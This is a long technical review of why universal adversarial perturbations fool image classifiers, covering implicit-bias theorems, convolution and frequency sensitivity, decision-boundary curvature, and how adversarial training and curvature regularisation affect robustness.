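Many settings of a network's weights can classify the same training data perfectly. Gradient descent tends to reach some of these settings rather than others, and this tendency is called its implicit bias. Two theoretical papers prove that this bias can itself produce a universal direction. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves it for training examples, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples.

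Both papers consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a network N with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The training method is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. By earlier results that both papers use, once the training loss is small enough the weights θ approach, in direction, a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example x_i

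For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints also put the boundary as far as possible from the data. Vardi and colleagues show that in a network with a hidden layer, minimizing the weights can conflict with maximizing this distance.

Their theorem assumes that all inputs have norm √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If p is the largest inner product between two inputs in absolute value, there may be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) training examples. Frei and colleagues instead assume k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres μ_1, …, μ_k of norm √d, each surrounded by Gaussian noise, and a single label for each cluster. The number of examples may then be far larger than d. If each class has at least a share c of the clusters, they construct the vector

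z = η Σ_q y_q μ_q, with ‖z‖ at most a constant times √( d/(c²k) )

where η is a positive scale factor. For nearly all new inputs, subtracting z from a positive example or adding it to a negative one changes the label. A network exists for the same data whose labels withstand any perturbation up to √d/8, so the data do not force the weakness.

A single vector can therefore act as an adversarial perturbation for all inputs only if its sign depends on the class. In the flat-model theorem's terms, z is a universal direction, and each sign of z gives a universal perturbation for one class.

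### Three networks for the same clusters

An example shows why small weights favour a shared direction. It has d = 10,000 and 100 perpendicular centres of norm 100, half positive and half negative. Each of the following networks gives every centre the correct score of +1 or −1.

- Thresholds: N(x) = Σ_j y_j ReLU( 2μ_j·x/d − 1 )
- No thresholds: N(x) = Σ_j y_j ReLU( μ_j·x/d )
- Averaged: N(x) = ReLU( Σ_pos μ_j·x/d ) − ReLU( Σ_neg μ_j·x/d )

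The first two follow an example by Vardi and colleagues, and the third merges all the hidden units of a class into one. To compare sensitivity, add v = −η Σ_j y_j μ_j to a positive centre. In the network without thresholds, this lowers the centre's own unit from 1 to 1 − η and raises each of the 50 negative units from 0 to η. The score reaches zero when

1 − η − 50η = 0

so η = 1/51. The sum of the signed centres has norm 1,000, so v has norm 19.6. The same calculation for the other networks gives the last column of the table. The sums of squared weights are for layers scaled to make the sum as small as possible without changing the scores.

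| Network | Sum of squared weights | Distance from a centre to the boundary | Length of the shared vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 200 | 50 | 500 |
| No thresholds | 2.0 | 14 | 19.6 |
| Averaged | 0.28 | 10 | 10 |

The thresholds keep each unit switched off until an input comes close to its centre, so small steps towards many other centres have no effect. But thresholds require larger squared weights. Without them, every centre is at the point where all the other units begin to respond, and a vector that contains a little of each centre triggers 50 small responses at once. In the averaged network, the shared vector is exactly the minimal perturbation for every positive centre. The ranking by weights is only a guide to what training does, because gradient flow may stop at a stationary point that is not the minimum, but the theorems cover every stationary point.

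The example also settles whether one fixed vector could fool both classes. In the network without thresholds, adding any vector v to centre μ_i gives the score

S + y_i b_i, with S = Σ_j y_j ReLU( v·μ_j/d )

where b_i lies between 0 and 1. The term S is the same for every centre. It must be negative to change a positive label and positive to change a negative one, so no fixed vector does both. With balanced classes, the fooling rate on the centres is at most 50%. Jetley and colleagues saw similarly constant shifts in image networks, but there both signs could raise a class's score.

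### From the theorems to trained networks

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent can produce something like the averaged network, in which each hidden unit's weights represent an average of the cluster centres even when the data contain many separate features. This leaves the network vulnerable to perturbations against that average. They report the same tendency in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also find that more detailed supervision can improve robustness, so the averaging depends on which distinctions the labels encode.

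Vardi and colleagues tested their prediction on random points with up to 1,000 coordinates. The perturbation changed the labels of all the examples at the margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set, even when there were many more examples than the theorem allows. The perturbation's length stayed well below √d and hardly changed across network widths from 100 to 8,000 units.

The labels in this experiment were random, so no direction separated the classes beyond the training set, but a shared weak direction still appeared. This counts against the view that such directions exist only because they reflect real differences between classes, although the direction was tested on the training points, with its sign chosen by label.

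The theorems cover a much simpler setting than ImageNet. They apply to two classes and networks with one fully connected hidden layer, and the cluster assumption makes the data linearly separable with high probability. The assumption's stated constants are also restrictive. For 150,528 input dimensions and exactly perpendicular cluster centres, they allow at most 8 clusters when the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, and not even one cluster when it is 1. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters.

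Gradient flow does not always produce a fragile network. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper titled *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*, which concerns Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres. If gradient flow can learn a robust classifier on data so similar to those of Frei and colleagues, the fragile outcome must depend on further assumptions about the network or the noise.

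### Waves, photographs and convolution

Part of the sharing could come from the architecture before any training takes place. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. Suppose its input is a single channel containing a wave of frequency ω, and ignore the edges of the image. If the filter has weights h(s), the output at position t is

Σ_s h(s) e^(iω(t−s)) = ( Σ_s h(s) e^(−iωs) ) e^(iωt)

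Convolving a wave with a filter gives the same wave multiplied by a number. Training can change the number but not the wave, so waves are singular vectors of the layer for every image and every set of weights. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, by Tsuzuku and Sato, applies the linearity hypothesis to convolutional networks and concludes that they are sensitive to the directions of Fourier basis functions, which are waves of this kind. The calculation is exact only for the convolutions, since ReLUs mix frequencies.

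Convolution also suggests why v and −v might work equally well. Shifting a wave by half a wavelength turns it into its negative. If a network gives shifted copies of an image the same label, subtracting a wave from an image has the same effect on the label as adding the wave to a shifted copy of the image. Shifted images are still typical images, so the two signs should have about the same fooling rate. But they may fool the network on different images, and the argument doesn't establish how high the rate is.

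A network could be sensitive to waves because of its convolutions or because of its training images. Photographs have similar statistics at every position, so the directions in which they vary independently are nearly waves. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues set out to find why networks are unusually robust at some frequencies. They cite Tsuzuku and Sato and *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) for this observation.

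In a LeNet trained on MNIST and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the decision boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far away in high-frequency ones. To test whether the architecture caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained the networks again. If the architecture were the cause, the pattern should have stayed the same, but it moved with the data, and the boundary was now close in high-frequency directions. The swap made no obvious difference for CIFAR-10, where the distances had already been fairly even.

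The training images thus largely determine which frequencies are vulnerable. The new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one, so the architecture may also have some effect. The test can't show why the relevant directions are waves, because the swapped images contain the same waves at different strengths. Convolution can't be essential to shared directions, since universal perturbations also work on vision transformers, and the theorems on implicit bias use fully connected networks.

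### Curvature, aligned gradients and transfer

Discriminative features alone imply only that gradients near different images lie in the same few directions. They also imply curvature if the network responds the same way to a feature and its negative. Suppose a class score rises with |u·x|, where u is the feature. Moving an image with little of the feature in either direction along u then brings it closer to that class, so the boundary with the class curves around the image. Jetley and colleagues' argument about contrast in natural images gives a reason to expect this symmetric response. They also found that class scores tend to change steeply along high-curvature directions over a wide interval around the image, which would explain why gradient-based and curvature-based methods find similar subspaces.

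The theorems on implicit bias predict aligned gradients with opposite signs for the two classes. They give no reason for the boundary to bend around images of both classes, so they can't explain LeNet's 85% fooling rate under random vectors of either sign. Averaging over more than two classes might produce several boundaries around each image, but neither theorem covers that case. Convolution makes the two signs equally effective on average, which is compatible with curvature but doesn't imply it.

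Implicit bias gives the most precise explanation of transfer between networks. The vector z depends only on the cluster centres, so it works on every network that gradient flow can reach, regardless of width or starting weights. Discriminative features also predict transfer between networks that learn from the same images, but less reliably, because networks with equal accuracy can use different features. Shared features would help explain why LeNet and NiN have similar curved subspaces.

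Neither account explains why universal perturbations transfer best between similar architectures, even when all the networks were trained on ImageNet. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for perturbations computed separately for each image. Perturbations made for one ResNet reproduced 82% to 91% of its errors on four other ResNets and lowered their accuracy by 39 to 56 points, but they transferred less well to vision transformers. Architecture therefore seems to influence which available features a network uses and how it uses them.

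Adversarial training can also strengthen the overlap. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the similarity between two classifiers' adversarial sensitivities was consistently positive when both had trained on adversarial examples, even if their architectures differed, but near zero when either had ordinary training. Attacks also transferred better between the adversarially trained classifiers. This may be because adversarial training rules out many features that networks could otherwise use, so different networks end up using the same few.

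The near-zero similarity between ordinary classifiers concerns perturbations made for single images, so it need not conflict with the transfer of universal perturbations between such networks. A perturbation for one image can exploit any weakness near that image, including weaknesses peculiar to one network. A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of images, so the search favours directions that recur across them, and different networks may also share those directions.

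## What happens when curvature is reduced

If shared curvature makes a network vulnerable to universal perturbations, flattening its decision boundary along the shared directions should make it less vulnerable. Several groups have altered networks in ways that are relevant to this prediction, although most were trying to make networks more robust rather than to test the theory.

### Retraining on universal perturbations

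In the earliest attempt, which did not target curvature directly, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F against pools of ten universal perturbations. Each round lasted five epochs, and each training image had a 50% chance of receiving a perturbation from the current pool. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2% after one round but rose to 80.0% after a second, and further rounds did not improve on 76.2%.

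The geometric explanation is that removing ten directions leaves most of a shared subspace intact. In the theorem for curved boundaries, reducing the subspace from 100 dimensions to 90 increases the bound by only about 4% at κ = 0.01. The same argument applies to a subspace of normals, so the experiment does not distinguish shared curvature from shared normals.

The fooling rate did not keep falling, although it should have if each round of training had permanently removed ten directions. Either the subspace has far more than 100 dimensions, or the network regains old weaknesses while it trains against new ones. The second pool of perturbations replaced the first, so the second round did nothing to keep the network from becoming sensitive to the first ten again.

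Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that networks overfit to a set of perturbations that stays fixed as the weights change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found that adding perturbations at full length led to more overfitting, so they scaled each one to the shortest length that fooled the network on the given image. The error rate on clean images still rose slightly.

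Later results suggest that the training procedure was at least partly responsible. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) updated a single perturbation alongside the weights after every batch. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8, a universal perturbation cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.2% to 9.2%. The accuracy of the network trained their way fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) also obtained a robust CIFAR-10 network, at a limit of 16, by training against an accumulating collection of universal perturbations. Neither result rules out a large reserve of weak directions in VGG-F, but such a reserve does not make retraining ineffective in general.

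### Adversarial training and the curvature of the loss

Adversarial training uses perturbations computed separately for each image. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) examined how it changes a network's geometry. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and trained them further on DeepFool perturbations. Afterwards, the decision boundaries were flatter and further from the images in planes containing the normal and a random direction.

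The group also computed the Hessian of the loss ℓ at 100 test images. Its eigenvalues were much smaller after the additional training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong attack that could change each colour value by at most 4 rose from 0.2% to 56.9%. A one-step attack left the retrained network with 61.0% accuracy, so it was now nearly as effective as the strong attack. A nearly linear loss would produce this pattern, because a single gradient step then finds a perturbation close to the best one.

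A quadratic approximation links the curvature of the loss to the distance to the boundary. Let g be the gradient of the loss at an image, and let c be the amount by which the loss must rise for the label to change. If ν is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and u its eigenvector, the minimal perturbation r satisfies

(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ) ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1 )

If ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and g·u = 0.5, the minimal perturbation has a length between 1 and 2 when ν is close to zero, between 0.73 and 1 when ν = 1, and between 0.36 and 0.40 when ν = 10. Increasing the curvature ν therefore brings the boundary closer when the gradient and c are held fixed.

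This bound is on the distance to the boundary, and the theorem on universal perturbations expresses their length as a multiple of that distance. Reducing the curvature of the loss could therefore make an image harder to attack without changing how long a universal perturbation has to be relative to a minimal one.

To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, the group built a regulariser called CURE, which penalises curvature without using adversarial examples. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of H equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z. Since only a few eigenvalues are large, CURE saves computation by using one direction in which it expects high curvature, the sign pattern of the gradient scaled to length 1:

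L = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², with z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖

Training minimises ℓ + γL, where γ sets the penalty's strength. The step h rises to 1.5 in pixel values, so the penalty includes gradient changes across the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear regions. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, with attacks that change each colour value by at most 8.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | Wide ResNet, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | Wide ResNet, attacked |
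|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

In his thesis, Moosavi Dezfooli describes the result as on par with adversarial training, although CURE's accuracy on attacked images was 4 to 7 points lower. The robustness at this limit was real, since running the attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that does not use gradients did no better. But every attack computed a separate perturbation for each image, so the experiment does not test the claim about universal perturbations.

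### Loss curvature and boundary curvature

CURE flattens the loss, whereas the theory of universal perturbations concerns the boundary. For two classes the relation is simple. With F as the rival score minus the image's own score, the usual loss is ℓ = ln(1 + e^F). Writing s for 1/(1 + e^(−F)), the model's probability for the rival class, we get

∇ℓ = s∇F

∇²ℓ = sH + s(1 − s)∇F∇Fᵀ

where H is again the Hessian of F. For a unit vector v tangent to the boundary, v·∇F = 0 and the last term vanishes. At a boundary point, therefore,

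vᵀ(∇²ℓ)v / ‖∇ℓ‖ = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

which is the boundary's curvature along v. The loss gives the right answer if we take its Hessian at the boundary, restrict it to tangent directions and divide by the length of the gradient. With more classes this holds approximately wherever only two of them have appreciable probability.

Studies of loss curvature usually omit at least one of these steps, so a drop in loss curvature may not mean that the boundary became flatter. For example, a linear classifier has a flat boundary and H = 0, but its loss has curvature s(1 − s)‖w‖² along the normal w. Halving all its scores reduces this curvature for an image near the boundary without moving the boundary.

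Much of the loss curvature in trained networks seems to lie along the normal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.43 between the gradient and the most curved direction of the loss, rising to 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. CURE also applies its penalty along a direction close to the gradient, whereas the construction of S_c projects out the normal direction. Total loss curvature fell during CURE training, so tangent directions may also have become flatter, but the group did not measure that separately.

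Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary itself. They argue that earlier studies got wrong curvatures by projecting the Hessian, and they tested this on spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal one divided by the radius. For the formula that uses the unit normal, the average error in n dimensions was always 1/n of the true value. This is exactly the error that results if the formula gives a spurious zero for the normal direction and correct values for all the others. The formula with an unnormalised gradient had much larger errors on spheres of radius 1 and 10, but smaller ones at radius 0.1. The projection with a unit normal is therefore still correct for tangent directions, and the derivation above holds.

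In the ResNet-50 networks tested, adversarial training flattened the boundary more in the subspaces where it lies closest to the image than in random ones. Measuring those subspaces gives better evidence than measuring a random slice, which could easily miss a few curved directions. But the ordinary network's mean curvature there tended to be negative, so part of the flattening removed bends away from the image. The theorem for curved boundaries depends on bends around the image, in directions that many images share, and lower overall curvature does not show that those bends became weaker.

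The scale of measurement also matters, because a boundary can be flatter near the images and less flat over long distances. In Gupta and colleagues' digit experiments, hyperplanes fitted the boundaries of the adversarially trained network worse than those of the ordinary network, although random vectors from the leading singular directions fooled the adversarially trained network far less often.

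### Low curvature without small gradients

Adversarial training and CURE change more than curvature. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, tried to isolate it by measuring normalised curvature, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the loss Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves this measure unchanged. (Multiplying the class scores does not, as the linear example shows.)

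They bounded the whole network's curvature by a sum over its layers, then penalised the parts of that sum. Their activation function can be adjusted from a straight line to a ReLU, and training pushes it towards the straight line. Other changes limit how much each layer can stretch its input. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where all the networks had clean accuracies between 76% and 78%. Attack sizes are measured in the Euclidean norm.

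| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at norm 0.1 | Accuracy at norm 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Smoother activations and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
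| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Two methods cut curvature to about a quarter of its original value while leaving the gradients large, and neither improved accuracy under attack by more than about two points. Every method that more than halved the gradient norm improved that accuracy by more than 20 points. CURE and the gradient penalty reached the same gradient norm and nearly the same robustness, although CURE left more curvature. CURE may therefore improve robustness more by shrinking gradients than by lowering curvature, contrary to what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded.

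Curvature still had some effect. Adding the low-curvature method to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 points at norm 0.05 and by 4.6 points at norm 0.2, even though the gradients grew slightly. Curvature should matter more for longer perturbations, since its contribution grows with the square of their length. Universal perturbations are many times longer than minimal ones, so curvature may affect them substantially even if it has only a weak effect on short attacks.

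*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) controls curvature more strictly, by penalising an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change anywhere in input space. If that bound is L, the boundary's curvature cannot exceed L/‖∇F‖ in any direction, shared or not. A small L does not by itself guarantee a flat boundary, because the curvature can still be large where ‖∇F‖ is small.

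Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, also notes that most studies measure the curvature of the loss or the scores. Sun estimated boundary curvature without access to the network's derivatives and found that it correlated with adversarial robustness across a wide range of classifiers. This correlation does not establish that lower curvature causes robustness, because flatter boundaries may also be further from the images.

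### Universal perturbations after adversarial training

Adversarial training protects against universal perturbations of moderate size. Shafahi and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 networks with universal perturbations that changed each colour value by at most 8.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 91.4% | 51.0% |
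| Adversarial, multi-step attack | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Against a universal perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% |

After multi-step adversarial training, a universal perturbation lowered the network's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Perturbations computed separately for each image were far more damaging. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report 45.8% accuracy under such attacks, at the same perturbation limit, for an adversarially trained wide ResNet with the same clean accuracy.

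Part of this protection follows from logic alone. Mummadi and colleagues point out that an attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each image can also choose the same one for all. The average loss under the best universal perturbation therefore cannot exceed the average loss under the best separate ones. Any training that lowers the average loss under separate perturbations also lowers this upper bound on the loss under a universal one, whatever it does to curvature.

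Adversarial training also increases the distance to the boundary. Interpolating between the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report gives a median distance of about 0.11 for their ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.84 for the adversarially trained one, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every colour value by 8 out of 255 has norm 1.74, which is about 16 times the median distance for the ordinary network and twice that for the adversarially trained one. If the boundary is flat, a step twice as long as the distance to it must be within 60 degrees of the normal to cross it. A single vector of that length could therefore cross the boundary for most images only if each of their unit normals had a component of at least 0.5 along it.

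If the networks that Shafahi and colleagues tested had similar margins, the test was much milder for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one. A perturbation sixteen times the adversarially trained network's margin would change pixel values by about 60 out of 255, which is visible. Mummadi and colleagues found that universal perturbations strong enough to fool their adversarially trained networks were clearly visible and contained patterns from the target scene.

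Adversarially trained networks can remain vulnerable to universal perturbations at larger norms. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, standard adversarial training gave no robustness on CIFAR-10 at a norm limit of 16. This may show that the shared directions survive, but the training itself may have failed at such a large limit. Shafahi and colleagues say that training against a separate perturbation for each image works only for small datasets and small limits, and that universal attacks on ImageNet commonly use limits too large for it. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) reports fooling rates mostly below 30% on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which suggests that the training reduces the vulnerability without eliminating it.

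### Separating curvature from margins

On CIFAR-10, universal perturbations lost more of their effect than perturbations computed separately for each image, which suggests that the interventions reduced both kinds of vulnerability. Larger margins are the best-supported cause of both reductions, because they are known to grow under adversarial training and would be enough to explain the drop at a limit of 8. Lower curvature may have contributed, but the studies that measured it tested separate perturbations, and the studies that tested universal perturbations measured accuracy instead.

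The curved model predicts different effects for the two causes. In this model, a purely sideways step crosses the boundary at length √(2R/k), where R is the margin, or distance to the boundary, and k is the boundary's curvature in a shared direction, both in pixel units. With flat boundaries and shared normals, the length of the universal perturbation is instead proportional to R. The table applies these formulas to an eightfold increase in margin, which is roughly the difference between the two ResNet-50 networks, and to a fourfold reduction in curvature.

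| Change to the network | Minimal perturbation | Universal perturbation, curved model | Universal perturbation, flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature ÷ 4 | same length | 2 times as long | same length |
| Margin × 8 | 8 times as long | 2.8 times as long | 8 times as long |
| Both | 8 times as long | 5.7 times as long | 8 times as long |

The first row describes the most informative experiment. The low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues are nearly suitable for it already, because their loss curvature is a quarter of the ordinary network's while their accuracy under small attacks computed separately for each image is almost the same. An experimenter would first have to confirm that the boundary had flattened too, by measuring signed curvature at boundary points along S_c. The experimenter would then find the shortest universal perturbation that reaches a fixed fooling rate in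 each network, and compare the lengths as multiples of the median distance to the boundary.

S_c would have to be recomputed for each network, since training may move the curved directions rather than remove them. Testing both v and −v would help detect any remaining curvature. If the boundary flattened along S_c but universal perturbations stayed just as short, shared curvature could not be their main cause in that network.

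## Where the geometric theory fails

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues end the 2017 *Analysis* by advising that, to build robust classifiers, it is "key to suppress this subspace of shared positive directions". Their theorem only partly supports this advice. It shows that a short universal perturbation exists if the decision boundary bends around most images in shared directions, but not that a network without such directions is safe. The theorem also relies on conditions that are hard to meet or to check in a real network.

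### Sufficient but not necessary

Both theorems give an upper limit on how long a universal perturbation needs to be when images share normals or curved directions. Neither gives a lower limit for a network in which images share none of these directions.

For flat boundaries, a partial lower limit is easy to derive. Suppose each image has one flat boundary at distance 1, with unit normal n. A vector v of length t crosses it only if n·v is at least 1, so every fooled image adds at least 1 to the sum of (n·v)² over the images. The average of (n·v)² is at most λt², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of nnᵀ. Therefore

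fooling rate ≤ λt²

If the normals point evenly in all directions, λ is 1/d. At CaffeNet's input size, a vector 39 times as long as the distance to the boundary would then fool at most 1% of images. Fooling 85.6% requires a λ of at least 0.00056, which corresponds to a leading singular value of at least 5.3 for the matrix of 50,000 normals. The plot in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis stops at 5, so it does not show whether CaffeNet's value reaches 5.3. The real threshold is somewhat lower, because some images lie closer to the boundary than others.

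This lower limit no longer holds when boundaries curve or an image has several of them. In the ball that Dohmatob and colleagues studied, the gradients cover all directions evenly, yet every sufficiently long vector is a universal perturbation. Parallel flat boundaries at regular intervals have no curvature, yet one step across them changes nearly every label. Flattening S_c would therefore remove one known cause of universal perturbations but leave others in place.

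The best reply is that the 2016 search procedure uses no information about curvature, yet the perturbations it found for CaffeNet and LeNet ran along strongly curved directions. Shared curvature may not be necessary for universal perturbations in general, but the procedure does seem to have exploited it in those two networks.

### How far the quadratic must hold

The curved theorem needs its quadratic model to hold over the full length of the perturbation, which for CaffeNet is about 39 times the distance to the boundary. Errors in the model that are small near the image can grow enough over that distance to change the result.

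For example, let the image be at the origin with the nearest boundary point directly above it at height 1. In the quadratic model with κ = 0.01, the boundary's height at a sideways distance t is roughly 1 − 0.01t², so a sideways step crosses it at t = 10. Now suppose the true height is

1 − 0.01t² + 0.000025t⁴ = (1 − 0.005t²)²

At t = 1 the extra term is only 1/400 of the quadratic one, far too small to notice when measuring curvature. But this boundary falls just to the image's level at t = 14, then rises again. If the extra term were slightly larger, the boundary would never reach that level. At t = 39 the boundary is 44 distances above the image, whereas the quadratic model puts it 14 below.

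An ImageNet classifier also has boundaries with 998 classes besides the image's own and the nearest alternative. These boundaries don't weaken the theorem's guarantee, which requires only that the label change. If the perturbation crosses into a third class before it reaches the fitted surface, the label has still changed. The guarantee fails only if the original class reappears beyond that surface.

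Other classes are a bigger problem for the explanation. If a perturbation moves an input into a third class before it crosses the nearest boundary, the label changes because that class was nearby, not because of the curvature measured at the nearest boundary. A high fooling rate does not show which of these caused the label changes.

Jetley and colleagues state that their argument depends on the second-order approximation holding over a wide enough range and for a variety of images. The most direct evidence on this is their finding that the target class's score keeps rising along the most curved directions until it exceeds every other class's, so the prediction does not usually return to the original class. This steady rise matters more than the exact quadratic shape, because the theorem only requires the class region to stay inside the fitted surface.

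Random vectors from S_c about 11 distances long changed 85% of LeNet's labels, which is further support. All these tests used networks for small images. For ImageNet, the evidence that the bending continues far enough is a few drawn sections for CaffeNet and VGG-16.

### Dominant labels

Universal perturbations send most images to a few labels, even though the search for them doesn't target any particular label. The theorems cover only the nearest boundary, so they predict that the label will change but not what the new label will be. If each image crossed its nearest boundary, a dog would usually be relabeled as a similar breed and a truck as a similar kind of truck.

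In the 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) tested that guess on a small convolutional network that sorts one-second recordings into 12 classes, such as "left", "stop" and "silence". The network classified all one million randomly generated waveforms as silence, yet silence was not a dominant label. In nine of ten runs, most of the recordings whose label changed under the universal perturbation were classified as "left" or "unknown".

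The test is evidence against "left" and "unknown" taking up large regions of the space as a whole. But it used random waveforms, which are nothing like speech, so the two labels could still take up much of the space near real recordings, where the perturbations act.

Vadillo and colleagues then barred the search from stepping towards "left", and "unknown" became the dominant class in nine of ten new runs. When they barred both classes, the perturbations favoured "up", "right" or "go". The average fooling rate fell only from 37.9% to 33.8%. The network was evidently vulnerable in directions towards many classes, and the search followed the easiest ones.

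When the network received a universal perturbation with no recording, it classified it as the dominant class with high confidence. Vadillo and colleagues therefore searched for vectors that maximised this confidence, without using any recordings. The resulting vectors fooled the network on 33% of test recordings when the target was "left", 30% for "unknown", and 17% to 26% for the other classes. The network classified most of the fooled recordings as the target class. The search used no information about decision boundaries near recordings, yet its best vectors fooled the network nearly as often as those from the usual procedure.

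Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) draw a similar conclusion for photographs in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They argue that a universal perturbation is a feature in its own right and that the image acts as noise added to it. They gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the resulting lists of 1,000 class scores (logits) by their Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. For a perturbation designed to make the network classify every image as a sea lion, the scores of the sum correlated strongly with the perturbation's scores and hardly at all with the image's. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead left a correlation of 0.91 with the image's scores. The perturbation also dominated, though less clearly, when it had no target class, which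 is the case the geometric theory addresses. These results are consistent with the geometric account. If the perturbation outweighs the image, different images cross into the same class after steps of similar length, so the scores are another way of describing shared geometry. The feature view also predicts the new label, but it doesn't explain why such a faint pattern outweighs a photograph.

Later work strengthens the case for untargeted perturbations. In *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021), a network's average scores for perturbed images were roughly proportional to its scores for the perturbation alone. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports that for every network tested, the most common new label was the one the network gave the perturbation itself. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports that targeted universal perturbations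 sharply lower entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in a network's layers, and attributes this to features in the perturbation that determine the class early.

The geometric theory can be extended to predict labels, but this takes curvature information for every class, whereas the theorem uses only the boundary with the nearest rival. Suppose that adding v changes the score of each class k by about the same amount a_k for every image. The new label is then the class with the largest sum of original score and a_k. If the a_k differ between classes by more than the original scores do, almost every image gets the same label. When v has no first-order effect, scaling it by t makes a_k grow as ½t²vᵀH_k v, where H_k is the Hessian of that class's score. Jetley and colleagues partly extend the theory this way by computing a separate set of curved directions for each target class.

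The new label depends on the network as well as the pattern. When Zhang and colleagues computed a sea-lion perturbation for AlexNet and added it to GoogLeNet's images, it changed 54.8% of the labels but turned only 0.01% of the images into sea lions. For the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, a sea-lion perturbation computed for either network changed about 83% of the other's labels, but it produced sea lions in only 14% of cases from VGG-16 to VGG-19 and 45% in the other direction. Networks therefore seem to share sensitive directions more than the classes those directions lead to, which fits a common subspace better than a common sea-lion feature.

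### Euclidean norm and the largest pixel change

The theorems measure a perturbation by its Euclidean norm, but most attacks limit the largest change to any colour value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their 2016 procedure under both kinds of limit, each set to about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image. The table gives fooling rates on the validation set.

| Network | Euclidean norm 2,000 | Largest change 10 |
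|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

VGG-16 is the most vulnerable network in the first column and nearly the least vulnerable in the second. Much of that reversal comes from the search procedure, since Zhang and colleagues later reached a 94.3% fooling rate on VGG-16 with the same limit of 10. Even so, a theory stated in one norm does not predict how the networks rank in the other.

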